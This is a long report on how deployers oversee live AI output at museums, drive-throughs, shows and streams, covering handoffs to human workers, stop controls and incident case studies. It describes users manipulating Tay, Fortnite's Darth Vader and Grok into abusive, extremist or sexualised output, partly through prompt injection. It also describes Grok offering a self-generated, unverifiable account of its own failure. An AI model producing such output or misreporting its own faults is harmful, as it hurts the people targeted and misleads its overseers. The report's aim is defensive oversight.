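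In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments and found that more automation improved performance while the automation worked but worsened it when the automation failed. Hurrying the person who takes over doesn't help. In a 2013 simulator study by Christian Gold and colleagues, drivers who had five seconds' warning before taking over acted sooner than those who had seven, but generally drove worse.

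The people in Endsley and Kiris's experiment had at least been watching, but a restaurant employee called away from the fryer or a chat worker busy with another customer has missed the conversation. They don't know that the driver has already said "no fries" twice, or that the system has just promised a discount, so they ask questions the customer has already answered or repeat an offer the customer has refused.

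None of these experiments involved conversations, so they don't show how much a late start hinders an employee who takes over a drive-through order. Employees who do so seem to do well. In Intouch Insight's 2025 study, orders were right 95% of the time when an employee took over, compared with 81% when the system handled the whole order. The sample was small, and the study compared these employees with the software, not with employees who had listened from the start. Employees can also catch up easily, because an order is short and the driver can repeat it in ten seconds. A customer who has spent twenty minutes disputing a bill would be much less willing to start again.

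### What a handoff summary can repair

A summary of a few lines can supply many of the missing facts. For a billing dispute, it can state what the customer wants, what the model has tried, what the customer has been promised and why the model escalated the conversation. People read about four words a second, so a 60-word summary takes about 15 seconds. The worker should greet the customer before reading it, so that the customer isn't left waiting in unexplained silence.

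But if the same model writes the summary, it may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the takeover. In the chili case, the summary would probably have listed the order as a combo with fries. The worker therefore needs the customer's exact words next to the summary, or preferably a recording, because a transcript can contain the same mishearing. The quickest check is to read the main point back to the customer and ask whether it is right.

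A summary also does little for a customer who has lost patience. The worker can read that the customer is angry, but still has to judge from the customer's voice whether they want an apology or just the food. The summary can't make up for the time the customer has lost, which is a reason to bring in a worker after two failures instead of five.

### How many conversations one person can cover

Suppose a restaurant chain employs off-site workers to take over orders. Each drive-through lane has one conversation at a time and takes 30 orders an hour. If 15% need a takeover and each takeover lasts a minute, a lane needs help for 4.5 minutes an hour, or 7.5% of the time. Call this share a. If one worker covers N lanes that need help independently of each other, the chance that two or more need it at a given moment is

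1 − (1 − a)ᴺ − Na(1 − a)ᴺ⁻¹.

For a driver who has just run into trouble, what matters is whether any of the other lanes already needs the worker. The chance of that is

1 − (1 − a)ᴺ⁻¹.

| Lanes per worker | Worker's time spent on takeovers | Two or more lanes need help at a given moment | A driver who needs help finds the worker busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 0.6% | 7.5% |
| 4 | 30% | 3% | 21% |
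| 10 | 75% | 17% | 50% |

If one worker covered ten lanes, half the drivers who needed help would have to wait for it, even though the worker would be free for a quarter of each hour. Even with four lanes, about one in five would wait. The true shares would be higher, because these figures leave out the queue that forms once someone is waiting.

Halving the takeover rate, as Checkers & Rally's reports doing, would cut that figure from one in five to 11%. Slow handoffs would raise it: if the worker needs an extra 20 seconds to catch up on each conversation, a rises to 10%, and with four lanes, 27% of drivers who need help would find the worker busy. Nobody can follow four conversations closely at once, so the worker can't avoid catching up by listening to every order from the start.

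Lanes also tend to need help at the same time. They are all busy at lunchtime, and if the chain launches a burger that is missing from the model's menu, drivers in every lane will ask for it on the same day. The off-site worker therefore needs a backup. When two drivers need help at once, the software should alert the second restaurant's own crew instead of leaving the driver with a model that has already failed to interpret the order.

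## Explaining odd output to the audience

On a stage or in a gallery, a performer or host can sometimes explain an odd output instead of correcting it, by giving it a meaning within a story or admitting that the system made a mistake. A restaurant worker who takes over an order has to correct it, because an explanation would still leave the customer with the wrong food.

### "Mysterious insight" in *Xanadu*

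The moderator of UCLA's *Xanadu* could stop a bad picture before it reached the screens, but some odd ones still appeared. According to Winick and colleagues, the performers guiding the audience explained these as "mysterious insight" into what the audience had meant. If a pair sketched a roller skate and got something closer to a winged boot, their guide could say the muse had seen more in the drawing than they had.

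This explanation fitted a story the audience already knew. The production presented the evening as a modern Greek ritual, with the guides as "acolytes" and the audience's sketches, music and dancing as offerings to the muses. The AI turned those offerings into scenery. People who leave a gift for a god don't expect to follow the god's reasoning, so a puzzling response seemed to belong in the show.

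The performers had also lowered expectations before anyone in the audience drew. The hero, Sonny, made a sketch on a borrowed phone during the song "Magic", then the acolytes drew to show what the system would accept and that rough scribbles were welcome. They did the same before each of the three drawing tasks. Winick and colleagues write that emphasising the group's contribution over perfect drawing made people less anxious about performing. The demonstrations probably also made the audience more forgiving of the pictures, since they had just watched a professional performer's scribble go through the same process.

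A later scene gave the AI a role in which people expect strangeness. A model looked at some of that night's sketches, chose three dance moves from a list of twelve and wrote a short poem about them. An actor playing the Oracle read the poem aloud and helped teach the moves. Oracles are supposed to be obscure, so clumsy verse would do no harm. A badly chosen dance move could injure someone, but the model could only pick from the twelve that people had chosen in advance.

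Winick and colleagues assessed the audience's experience of the show only informally, and they had no version without the ritual to compare it with. Their account shows that performers can explain odd pictures without stopping a musical, but not how many spectators were convinced or amused.

The team also worries that the story, by presenting AI as "divine machinery", could encourage people to see it as authoritative, impossible to understand or all-knowing. The show explained the human curation within the fiction instead of directly, although the team offered behind-the-scenes conversations to the public. A spectator who missed those conversations could easily have credited the AI with choices that a designer or moderator had made.

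"Mysterious insight" is especially open to this objection, because it suggests that the machine understood people better than they understood themselves. A performer could blame the machine without leaving the story. For example, an acolyte could say that the muse has spent three thousand years on Olympus and has never seen a roller skate.

### How improvisers justify a mistake

Improvisers turned mistakes into story long before they worked with AI. They treat anything someone says or does on stage as an "offer", which the other actors accept and connect to what has already happened. They call this justification. Branch and colleagues explain in their 2021 account of GPT-3 as a narrator that no offer is wrong in itself, and that a scene's success depends on how well the actors fit new statements into it. One performer recalled playing a sad character when the narration announced that the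 character was happy. The performer had to find a reason for the change and thought the result was funny.

Justification can work even for a plain error, as in the same production's pizzeria scene, where the short-lived "Sally" existed only because the operator had mistyped "Sandra". In the story, Sandra went on to another restaurant and became a great pastry chef. Branch and colleagues credit the cast with turning the mistake into comic relief and a chance to acknowledge the audience, without disrupting the story.

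The joke worked partly because the text given to GPT-3 used the right name from the next scene on. Otherwise the narration would probably have kept bringing Sally back, and the actors would have had to justify her every time.

The AI's role in the scene also affects how much oddness the actors can use. In the pizzeria story, the boss was cruel, then apologetic, then helpful to Sandra. Branch and colleagues argue that such inconsistency might ruin a scene if the AI were playing a character. When the AI is the narrator, they argue, it pushes the actors to let their characters change, which improvisers find hard to do on their own.

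All this depends on an audience that has agreed to it, and a family visiting a maritime museum to learn about ships has not. Mirowski and colleagues describe a tacit agreement in improvised comedy, where spectators know that making up material live is difficult and the form "celebrates failure". They also note that absurdist theatre needs a supportive audience. *More than Human*, which Gunter Lösel produced in 2019, went further and dropped justification altogether. One actor took lines from a language model, and the cast did not try to make sense of them. The show followed the Dadaists, early twentieth-century artists who used nonsense deliberately.

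### LuminAI, an AI dance partner

LuminAI is a projected figure that tracks a human dancer with a motion-sensing camera and improvises movements in response. Winick and colleagues cite it as a precedent for treating an AI's unexpected moves as openings for a response. The study they cite is *Exploring Collaborative Movement Improvisation Towards the Design of LuminAI* (Trajkova, Long and colleagues, 2024). To learn how LuminAI should behave, the researchers held focus groups with 24 dance students who had improvised with each other, but they did not test how people respond to the AI.

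The students' comments still help explain how an odd movement becomes part of a dance. The students copied, repeated or altered a partner's movements to show interest in them. One said that no type of movement is good "until you make it good", and another said a bad session felt like "two solos". An odd move therefore works if the other dancer responds to it, much as an improvised line works if another actor justifies it.

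In *Bringing LuminAI to Life* (Kaur, Trajkova and colleagues, 2025), ten dance students and their instructor used the LuminAI system over 13 class sessions, kept diaries and finished with a public performance. LuminAI sometimes made shapes that no human body could hold, and the dancers enjoyed trying to imitate them. Some who had been sceptical came to value the AI as a source of ideas.

Technical faults were less welcome. LuminAI sometimes stuttered or failed to register a dancer's movements, which interrupted the improvisation. A dancer can work with an impossible shape, but a tracking failure stops the figure from responding. Similarly, on a gallery wall, a host can talk about a ship's sideways funnel but has little to say about a ship that nobody drew.

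Kaur and colleagues also found that the dancers did not make full use of LuminAI without a facilitator to guide them. If trained dancers needed a facilitator after weeks of practice, museum visitors with five minutes to spare will probably need a host. The findings come from performers' diaries and reflections, so they are little help in judging how the audience at the performance reacted to the odd movements. One of the researchers had also worked with most of the students before, which may have made the students' feedback kinder.

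Performers may be unusually tolerant of odd output. *Embodying the Glitch* (2022), a study of AI-generated movement in dance composition, reports that the people most drawn to the model's "mistakes" were dancers. A deployer should test its explanations on ordinary visitors, because its own staff may like faults that confuse the public.

### A spoken notice for blocked lines

Neuro-sama is an animated character on Twitch whose speech comes from a language model. When its filter blocks a line, the character says "filtered" instead. No operator has to step in, and viewers aren't left with an unexplained silence. They learn that software blocked something, but not what it was.

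The notice suits a character whose audience already enjoys seeing how it works. Annenberg School for Communication's *What Makes an AI Livestreamer Seem Real?* summarises a study by Wanyan Wu and Jessa Lingel, who examined 15 months of the streams and the official fan community. Lingel calls the character's glitches "a key part of her appeal". The developer, known as Vedal, also fixes the character's code during some streams while viewers suggest changes. *My Favorite Streamer is an LLM* (2025) found that unpredictable but entertaining exchanges attracted fans. This evidence concerns the character as a whole, so it can't show how much the notice contributes to the appeal.

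It also comes largely from people who like the character. Hu and Freeman (2026), in *Beyond a Conventional Chatbot*, analysed 1,891 comments from a YouTube channel where fans post clips of the streams. They acknowledge that such a channel may attract engaged viewers more than casual ones. People who found the glitches tiresome had probably stopped watching. Even the viewers who commented raised concerns about emotional harm, the training data and the difficulty of moderating a live stream.

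Harmful output could still get the channel banned, even though its audience enjoyed chaos. Hu and Freeman recount that Twitch temporarily banned it in early 2023 for "hateful conduct" after the character made controversial statements, including some expressing scepticism about the Holocaust. Vedal strengthened the filters.

A museum would have more trouble with a public notice. On the busy day in the earlier example, the moderator blocked 9 misfires and about 20 acceptable ships. If the wall displayed "filtered" each time, about two-thirds of the notices would follow a good drawing, and other visitors might assume that the child had drawn something rude. Some teenagers would also try to trigger the notice. With a neutral message, such as "This ship couldn't be finished", the museum can acknowledge the problem without accusing anyone.

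### Fiction and fact

An odd depiction of muses on roller skates in *Xanadu* doesn't mislead the audience about the real world. But the caption that had steamers crossing the Atlantic in 1750 is a factual claim, and visitors have good reason to believe what they read in a museum. If a host called the date a mysterious insight, visitors would still have the wrong date and might trust it more.

The host can use the mistake by asking the children whether ships had engines in 1750. The host must then give the right answer, and a moderator has to change the caption, because the next visitors will read it without hearing the conversation. Even these corrections may come too late, as the Chinese museum staff quoted earlier feared.

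Psychologists have found that people keep using information after learning that it is wrong. In a 1994 study by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, people read reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned flammable materials in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers still used the flammable materials to explain the fire, but they did so less if the correction supplied another cause. A museum should therefore replace a false caption with a true one where it can, rather than leave a blank space, and tell people what has changed.

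Some exhibits mix fiction and fact. Visitors know that the museum's talking sea captain is invented, but they may reasonably assume that the shipwrecks he describes are real. If he forgets his parrot's name, the host can explain that he is old, but somebody has to correct him if he gives the wrong year for a wreck. A false statement needs correcting if the audience will take it as true, even when the rest of the exhibit is made up.

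### What experiments found after an error

Researchers have tested apologies, explanations and denials mostly by having one person at a time interact with a robot or chatbot that makes a planned mistake.

Warning people in advance seems to help. In a 2010 study by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, 317 people read online scenarios about a service robot. A mistake badly damaged their opinion of the robot and the service, but the damage was smaller if they had been warned of the robot's limits. Apologies, compensation and a choice of what to do next also helped. People who cared about their relationship with a service responded best to an apology, while those who mainly wanted the job done preferred compensation. The warning resembles the demonstrations in *Xanadu*, although reading about a robot's mistake is very different from watching one's own drawing go wrong.

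The timing of an apology matters too. Paul Robinette and colleagues (2015) had 319 people follow a robot through a simulated office building. The robot made a mistake, then later offered to guide them out in an emergency. An apology, a promise to do better or an extra reason to trust the robot could restore trust if it came with that offer, but not if it came immediately after the mistake. A host who has apologised for one wrong caption might therefore repeat the apology when visitors reach the next screen.

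Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert (2023) compared four responses to a robot's mistakes. In their experiment, 240 people each worked with a robot that made three mistakes. Apologies, explanations and promises had similar effects over repeated mistakes, and denials were consistently the least effective. None of the four fully restored the robot's trustworthiness by the end. An explanation that an audience accepts the first time may therefore not work when the system generates a third malformed ship.

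Denial can also provoke people. In a 2019 study by Sarah Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues, 82 people played a competitive game against a robot that broke a promise. They were most likely to retaliate when the robot denied what it had done and its honesty, rather than its competence, was at issue. Explaining odd output as "mysterious insight" is also a denial of sorts, since it implies that nothing went wrong. The audience at a musical can enjoy the pretence, but a museum that explained a false date this way would be denying a real error.

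A less honest response may preserve more trust. Kantwon Rogers and colleagues (2023) gave people false advice from a robotic assistant in a driving simulation and then tested several apologies. The apology that preserved trust best did not admit that the assistant had lied. A museum should not use this kind of apology, because it wants visitors to trust its captions only as much as the captions deserve.

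With chatbots, offering a way forward seems to matter more than apologising. In 2019, Zahra Ashktorab and colleagues asked 203 online workers to compare eight ways for a chatbot to respond when it had trouble understanding someone. The workers generally preferred being offered options or an explanation. Ben Sheehan and colleagues (2020) ran two experiments in which people rated a chatbot that asked for clarification about as highly as one that made no error. The harbour software should likewise ask which word was meant before producing an image if it can't tell "ferry" from "fairy".

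Small faults can even make a robot more likeable. Nicole Mirnig and colleagues (2017) had 45 people talk to a robot and build with Lego following its instructions. Participants liked the robot better when it made mistakes, and did not rate it as less intelligent. The mistakes had trivial consequences, so the finding supports leaving a crooked funnel on the wall, but it can't be extended to serious errors such as a wrong medicine dose.

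Humour is harder to assess. Margaret Traeger and colleagues (2020) had 51 groups of three people play a collaborative game with a robot. In some groups the robot made "vulnerable" remarks, which included admissions of mistakes, personal stories and jokes. People in those groups talked to one another more and viewed their group more positively than people whose robot made neutral remarks or said nothing. The study combined jokes with other remarks, so it can't isolate the effect of the jokes.

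The groups in that experiment were also playing rather than watching. None of these studies showed an error to an audience, where one person's laughter can affect how others react and someone who knows the right date can call it out. A theatre could test this by alternating between two explanations from night to night and asking spectators afterwards whether they enjoyed the odd pictures and what they thought had caused them.

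### When to leave an output in view

The moderator should first decide whether anyone would be hurt by seeing or acting on the output for another minute. If so, it has to come down, however it might be explained. The moderator should then consider whether people are likely to leave believing something false. If they are, the output needs a correction. Output that passes both tests can stay, as long as somebody is there to explain it or the display can show a short explanation.

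| Misfire | In a story or game | Where people expect facts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Remove it | Remove it |
| False | Reframe it if nobody will take it as true | Correct it and say what was wrong |
| Technically broken | Reframe it | Admit the fault, and replace the output if information is missing |
| Wrong for this audience or purpose | Reframe it if it is merely out of place, remove it if it upsets people | Replace it with something suitable |

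A moderator who is unsure which column applies should use the right-hand one. Spoiling one joke in a theatre with an unnecessary correction does less harm than letting a false statement pass as fiction, which can mislead people who didn't realise it was fiction.

Even when an output can stay, the host's explanation should make fun of the program, not the participant. If the girl's steamer appears with its funnel sticking out of the side, the host can laugh at the program's mistake and offer to have the ship painted again, but should not suggest that the program faithfully copied her lopsided drawing.

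## Withdrawing bad output and stopping the system

The moderator at the harbour wall approves a ship without noticing the extremist emblem on its sail, and about thirty people see it. The staff have to take the ship down, find out what went wrong and decide when the system may generate again.

### The steps, in order

1. Cut the display and the sound. One control should do both, and it should act directly on the screen and loudspeakers, because the software may be the part that has failed. It should also cancel anything that is waiting to appear.
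2. Show a fallback, such as a painting of the empty harbour.
3. Save the log before anyone restarts or deletes anything. Staff need the visitor's input, the output, the instructions, the model version, the filter's score and the times when the picture went up and came down. If possessing the output might itself be illegal, as with a sexual image of a child, they should lock the log and call a lawyer instead of making copies.
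4. Estimate how many people saw the output, and whether they included children or anyone it depicted.
5. Look for copies. The wall may have sent the picture to the museum's website, a visitor's email or a recording. Staff should delete harmful copies, and correct false ones in the place where people saw them.
6. Fix the cause. This usually takes longest, and it should start with reproducing the failure offline, since otherwise nobody can tell whether the repair worked.
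7. Decide on the restart. Someone who did not make the repair should try the original input, variations on it, and a few outputs that the filter ought to block. After reopening, the moderator should hold every output for a while, even if the museum normally holds only some.

The first two steps should take seconds. The others can wait until the picture is no longer on display, but skipping any of them can cause a second incident, as several deployers have found.

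### Five seconds or thirty minutes

When an output stays up and new people keep arriving, the number who see it is roughly

viewers per second × seconds to action.

Suppose the museum's bot posts the ship online and 20 new people see it every second. If staff remove it after 5 seconds, 100 people have seen it. If they take 30 minutes, 36,000 have. If one viewer in a thousand saves the picture, there is about a 10% chance that anyone has a copy after 5 seconds, but after 30 minutes staff have about 36 copies to track down.

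In the gallery, the thirty people already in front of the wall see the ship no matter how fast the moderator responds. If another visitor arrives every ten seconds, a 30-minute response exposes 210 people and a 5-second response exposes about 30. The slower response takes 360 times as long but exposes about seven times as many people.

With speech, even a fast response can't undo the line that prompted it, unless the deployer has a broadcast delay. If 10,000 people are watching a livestream when a character says a slur, all 10,000 hear it. The response time only affects how many more such lines they hear. If the system produces one a minute, stopping it after 5 seconds means that offensive lines are heard 10,000 times in total, compared with about 300,000 times if it is stopped after half an hour.

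### Who can stop the system

A moderator may notice the emblem in five seconds and then spend ten minutes looking for a manager, which at 20 viewers a second exposes another 12,000 people. Everyone on duty who watches the output (the moderator, host, stage manager and technician) should therefore be able to stop it without asking permission. Toyota's assembly workers have long had a similar power. They can pull a cord that calls for help and stops the line if nobody can fix the problem quickly.

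People will sometimes stop the system needlessly, but the harm is limited. Suppose a stop lasts five minutes, during which 60 visitors would have put up ships. At the 4 units of harm used earlier for each lost ship, the stop does 240 units of harm. An emblem on the wall does 1,000, so stopping is worthwhile if the moderator sees more than a 24% chance that it will keep another emblem off the wall. A crooked funnel does 20, so a stop would have to prevent more than twelve of them to be worthwhile. Staff should save the stop control for harmful output and deal with other bad output one piece at a time.

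The museum should require a second person's agreement to restart the system, though not to stop it, because an extra ten minutes' delay in restarting does little harm. It should never blame anyone for a stop that turned out to be unnecessary, or the next person will hesitate to stop the system.

A bot that posts overnight needs someone on call who has the same authority. It also needs an automatic stop for patterns that software can count, such as a sudden jump in posts per minute.

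### Tay's accidental return

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that posted on Twitter and was supposed to learn from conversation. The Next Web (2016) reported that Tay's developers had filtered the public data behind it, and that staff including improvisational comedians had written some of its material. Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) said the company had tested Tay with varied groups of users but had overlooked the particular attack that followed.

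Some users coordinated to make Tay abusive, and it posted racist and sexist insults and praise for Hitler. Microsoft shut it down early on Thursday, according to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post. TechRadar's *Microsoft's chat bot is yanked offline* puts the running time at 16 hours, but that is counted from launch, so it overstates how long Microsoft took to respond to the first harmful post. The company deleted most of the posts, but screenshots kept circulating.

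By then Tay had posted more than 96,000 times, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. That averages 100 posts a minute. At that rate, even a 30-minute response would have allowed 3,000 more, and no single moderator could have read every post before it went out.

Microsoft apologised on 25 March while it worked on the software. On 30 March, Tay came back online. It posted the same sentence several times a second into the feeds of more than 200,000 followers, according to Meyer's *Microsoft's Tay 'AI' Bot Returns, Disastrously* (2016). Engadget's *Microsoft's Tay AI makes brief, baffling return to Twitter* (2016) reports that Tay was replying to its own posts, each of which triggered another. Microsoft made the account private within minutes and said it had activated Tay by mistake during testing. It later replaced Tay with another chatbot, Zo.

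In the second incident, which had little to do with offensive language, Microsoft was testing a system that could still post to the public account. After stopping a system, a deployer should revoke the password or key that lets it publish, and test it on a private account. Even a cap on posts per minute would have stopped the loop.

### An unfiltered backup in *Nothing, Forever*

Mismatch Media streamed *Nothing, Forever*, an endless animated parody of the sitcom *Seinfeld*, on Twitch. OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote the dialogue. In early February 2023, the main version of the model, Davinci, had an outage and the show began to cycle through empty rooms, according to a staff message quoted by Vice. To avoid interrupting the stream, the team switched to Curie, a less sophisticated version. The show's main character then made transphobic remarks in a stand-up routine.

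Twitch, not Mismatch Media, stopped the show by suspending the channel for 14 days on 6 February. Vice reports that the routine aired soon before the suspension, and no published source gives a more precise response time.

Shacknews' *AI Seinfeld banned on Twitch over transphobic jokes* quotes the makers as saying they "mistakenly believed" they were using OpenAI's moderation tools correctly. 404 Media's *'This…Is Horrible'* describes the backup as a system without content moderation. But in a Guardian report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Mismatch Media's Skyler Hartle blamed how Davinci had been using the moderation system. If he was right, the show may have had no working filter even before the outage, and the switch to Curie only revealed the problem.

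Mismatch Media said it would install OpenAI's tools properly before returning and look into a second moderation service. Peters reports that new moderation systems were in place (*The AI-powered Seinfeld spoof is set to return to Twitch*). The show restarted on 8 March (Peters, *The AI Seinfeld show will begin streaming again Wednesday following suspension*) after 30 days off the air, about twice as long as Twitch required.

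The empty rooms were only a technical fault, and viewers might have enjoyed them. A title card would have been safer than an untested model. If a deployer wants a backup model, its output has to pass through the same filter as the main model's, and staff should test this by sending through a line that the filter must block. The test takes a minute and would probably have revealed Mismatch Media's mistake.

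### Repairs to Fortnite's Darth Vader

Epic Games fixed its AI Darth Vader while players were still using it. The company had added the character to its online game Fortnite on 16 May 2025. Players could talk to the character, which answered in a synthetic copy of the voice of James Earl Jones, the late actor who had played the part. According to OECD's *Fortnite AI Incident* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generated the words and an ElevenLabs model generated the voice. Epic had set rules for the character, including a ban on flirting, and let players report what it said.

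PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* (2025) reports that the update went live at 7 am Eastern. By 8:30, people were sharing a clip in which a streamer prompted Vader to swear, and 40 minutes later another player posted a worse exchange. According to GamesRadar's *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader*, Epic said that it had pushed a fix within 30 minutes of the swearing and that this shouldn't happen again.

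Players soon found other ways to get offensive replies. Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up* describes a clip in which Vader seemed to use an anti-gay slur. PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025) quotes Epic announcing a separate fix for a reply to one particular word. Insider Gaming's *Epic is Rushing To Patch AI Darth Vader Slurs in Fortnite* finds that Epic fixed each problem quickly but was having trouble keeping up.

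Half an hour is fast for a change to a game with a huge audience. Only the player's own squad would have heard each line live, and one swear word hardly justifies removing Darth Vader. Slurs are more serious, and once a second kind of harmful output had appeared on the same morning, Epic could have switched off the conversation and left Vader in the game with recorded lines. The fixes also did nothing about the clips, where most people saw the problem.

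### Grok's replies in July 2025

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X that replies in public when users address it. In July 2025 the account posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, sometimes without anyone asking for them.

xAI's own account, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, is unusually precise. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, an update brought outdated instructions back into use. Staff noticed bad replies on the morning of 8 July and began to investigate. The update stayed live for 16 hours, which means until about 3 pm. If "morning" refers to Pacific time, at least three hours passed between noticing the problem and stopping it.

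xAI stopped only the part that was public. It froze the account, but people could still use the chatbot privately, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. That evening the company said it was removing the posts and had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) reported. The second measure suggests that any earlier check on finished replies was not doing much.

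To find the cause, the engineers removed parts of the instructions and compared the results, a method known as ablation. They concluded that a few lines telling Grok to match a user's tone and not be afraid to offend had led it to echo extremist posts. xAI removed the old code and restructured the system before the replies resumed. It also said it was publishing the new instructions.

Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points to a different change. xAI had updated Grok's public instructions over the preceding holiday weekend, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Czopek counts four revealing incidents, so one stray piece of code may not be the whole explanation.

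The investigation was careful, but nobody needed its results to stop the posts. If staff notice bad output the morning after an update, they can freeze the account at once, restore the previous version of the instructions, and look for the faulty line later. This requires a record of every change and a quick way to reverse the latest one.

### Grok's images in January 2026

Six months later, X users were asking the same account to edit photographs of real people into sexualised pictures, and Grok posted the results publicly. The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images in nine days and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them, or 41%, contained sexualised imagery of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample of about 20,000 images and estimated that Grok produced around 3 million sexualised images in 11 days,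 including images of men and children. It used an AI tool to classify the images and did not examine the prompts, so its estimate does not separate altered photographs from wholly generated pictures, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out.

Three million sexualised images in 11 days is about 190 a minute. At that rate, a 5-second response would have let through about 16 images, and a 30-minute response about 5,700.

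The response came in stages. On 9 January xAI limited the editing of existing images to paying users, which in Engadget's view only turned the abuse into a premium feature. On 14 January X announced that it had blocked all users from using the Grok account to edit images of real people into revealing clothing. According to DW, it also began to stop users from generating such images in places where they are illegal. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* adds that X promised to remove posts showing non-consensual nudity or child sexual abuse.

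Neither the block nor the removal was complete. The Washington Times (2026) cited several reports that the editing restriction was not yet working when X announced it, and TechSpot (2026) cited other reports that people could easily bypass it. In June, an investigation found that Grok was still hosting sexualised fake images of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

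X could have switched off all image editing on the first day and restored it once the block worked. Many harmless users would have lost the feature for a week or two, but the people in the photographs had never agreed to take part. The company should also have tried to get around its own block before announcing it.

### Narrow and broad repairs

A narrow repair deals with one output or one wording. A broad one switches off a function or the whole system.

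| Repair | Speed | Side effects | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the output | Seconds for one, months for millions | Very few | The system can produce another immediately |
| Block a phrase | Under 30 minutes for Vader's swearing | Harmless uses of the phrase disappear too | High, because users try other wordings |
| Rewrite the instructions | Hours or days, including tests | Other behaviour may change | Uncertain |
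| Restrict a function to some users | Days for Grok's images | Other users lose the function | The remaining users can continue |
| Disable the function | Seconds with a switch ready | Everyone loses the function | Low if the switch covers every route to it |
| Suspend the system | Seconds once someone decides | Everything stops | None until the restart |

Narrow repairs appeal to teams because they are quick and let the show continue. They suit faults that nobody is trying to cause, such as a wrong date in one caption. When people are trying to cause the failure, narrow repairs work poorly because those people can learn the new limit from each one.

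Suspending a system gives the deployer time but repairs nothing, so the deployer may restart it with the same fault. Tay was offline for six days and had a new fault when it came back.

The sensible order is to start with a broad restriction and narrow it as the evidence allows. X did the reverse with Grok's images, starting with a paywall and tightening the rules as the abuse and criticism continued. For a milder fault, a deployer can start with a narrow repair if it decides in advance when to stop relying on it. One workable rule is to switch off the function if a second harmful output of the same kind appears after a repair.

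Broad repairs are much quicker if the deployer has built the system in parts that can be turned off separately. A museum will be more willing to act if it can turn off the captions but keep the ships, or stop new drawings but keep the existing harbour, than if it can only turn off the whole wall.

### Grok again, in August 2026

On 11 August 2026 Grok's public account falsely accused Musk of a serious crime and called for his assassination. Users had apparently manipulated it into repeating text from their own profiles, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* (2026). The weakness resembles one from July 2025, when the account echoed other people's posts, although the technical causes may differ. The 2025 repair included restructuring the system "to prevent further abuse".

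This supports checking the finished reply as well as repairing whatever produced it. Users can supply text through a post, a profile, an image or a route nobody has anticipated, but every reply has to pass the same point before it becomes public. A filter there can detect a call for someone's death without tracing its source.

IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reports that the explanation circulating afterwards came from the chatbot, whose replies to people asking about the posts described them as a "prompt-injection glitch". Prompt injection means planting text that a model treats as instructions. The explanation is plausible, but a language model can produce a plausible explanation without access to its own logs, so a deployer should not base a repair or a restart on one.

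Later that month, some users of Grok's own website received paragraphs of nonsense. Сизов (2026), in *Grok продовжує надсилати користувачам нісенітниці*, a Ukrainian account of TechCrunch's reporting, says the trouble had begun by Wednesday morning. On Thursday, Grok's account on X was still pointing to a status page that showed every service fully operational, and advising users to start a new chat. The fault probably affected only a small group and did no obvious harm. But a monitor that only checks whether a system responds will not detect that the responses are gibberish. Unless someone reads a sample of the output, staff will learn about this kind of failure from the audience.

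In the second half of 2026, outside companies also stopped more AI products, as Twitch had stopped *Nothing, Forever*. On 25 November, Apple removed the chatbot app Talkie from its App Store over sexual content (AppleInsider, *AI chatbot companion app Talkie pulled from Apple App Store after investigation*, 2026). The app had 11 million monthly users, and reports alleged that its characters had sent sexual messages to children (Sorace, *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store*, 2026). In early December, Amazon withdrew AI toys for young children after tests found disturbing content and dangerous advice (IBTimes UK, *Amazon Pulls AI Toys After 'Chucky-Like' Accidents Expose Disturbing Dangers*, 2026).

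A shop or platform can stop a product when its maker has not, but it usually acts late and can't always reach the system itself. Twitch could end a stream for every viewer at once. Removing an app from a store normally prevents new downloads, but the app keeps working on phones that already have it. Similarly, withdrawing a toy from sale doesn't stop the toys already sold from talking. Only the company running the model behind those toys can do that, so it needs a way to switch off conversation on every device it has sold.

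## How often moderators miss bad output, and how to test them

The moderator who let the emblem onto the harbour wall looked at the picture and approved it. Fast withdrawal limits the damage from such a mistake, but the museum also needs to know how often to expect one. Published accounts of live shows give no figure, even for *Xanadu*, which relied on human review alone, or for Improbotics, whose curators sometimes chose poor lines. The best evidence comes from similar work elsewhere, such as radar operation, baggage screening and medicine.

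### Attention during a long watch

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts how the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to investigate in 1943 why British airmen were failing to spot German submarines on their radar. He had volunteers spend two hours watching a pointer that moved around a blank dial in small steps, one a second. Twelve times in each half hour, or about once in 150 steps, the pointer jumped a double step, and the volunteer had to press a key. Volunteers missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and 26% to 28% in each later half hour.

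Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. According to *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance*, even highly motivated people found it difficult to stay attentive for that long without making mistakes. But when Mackworth alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, people kept up their early performance.

His test most resembles the job of a moderator who watches a wall or listens to a livestream, ready to cut it off. The double jump was over in a moment, as a spoken slur is. A moderator who holds each picture for approval has an easier task, because the picture stays in front of them until they decide. A brief lapse in concentration won't necessarily make them miss a bad one.

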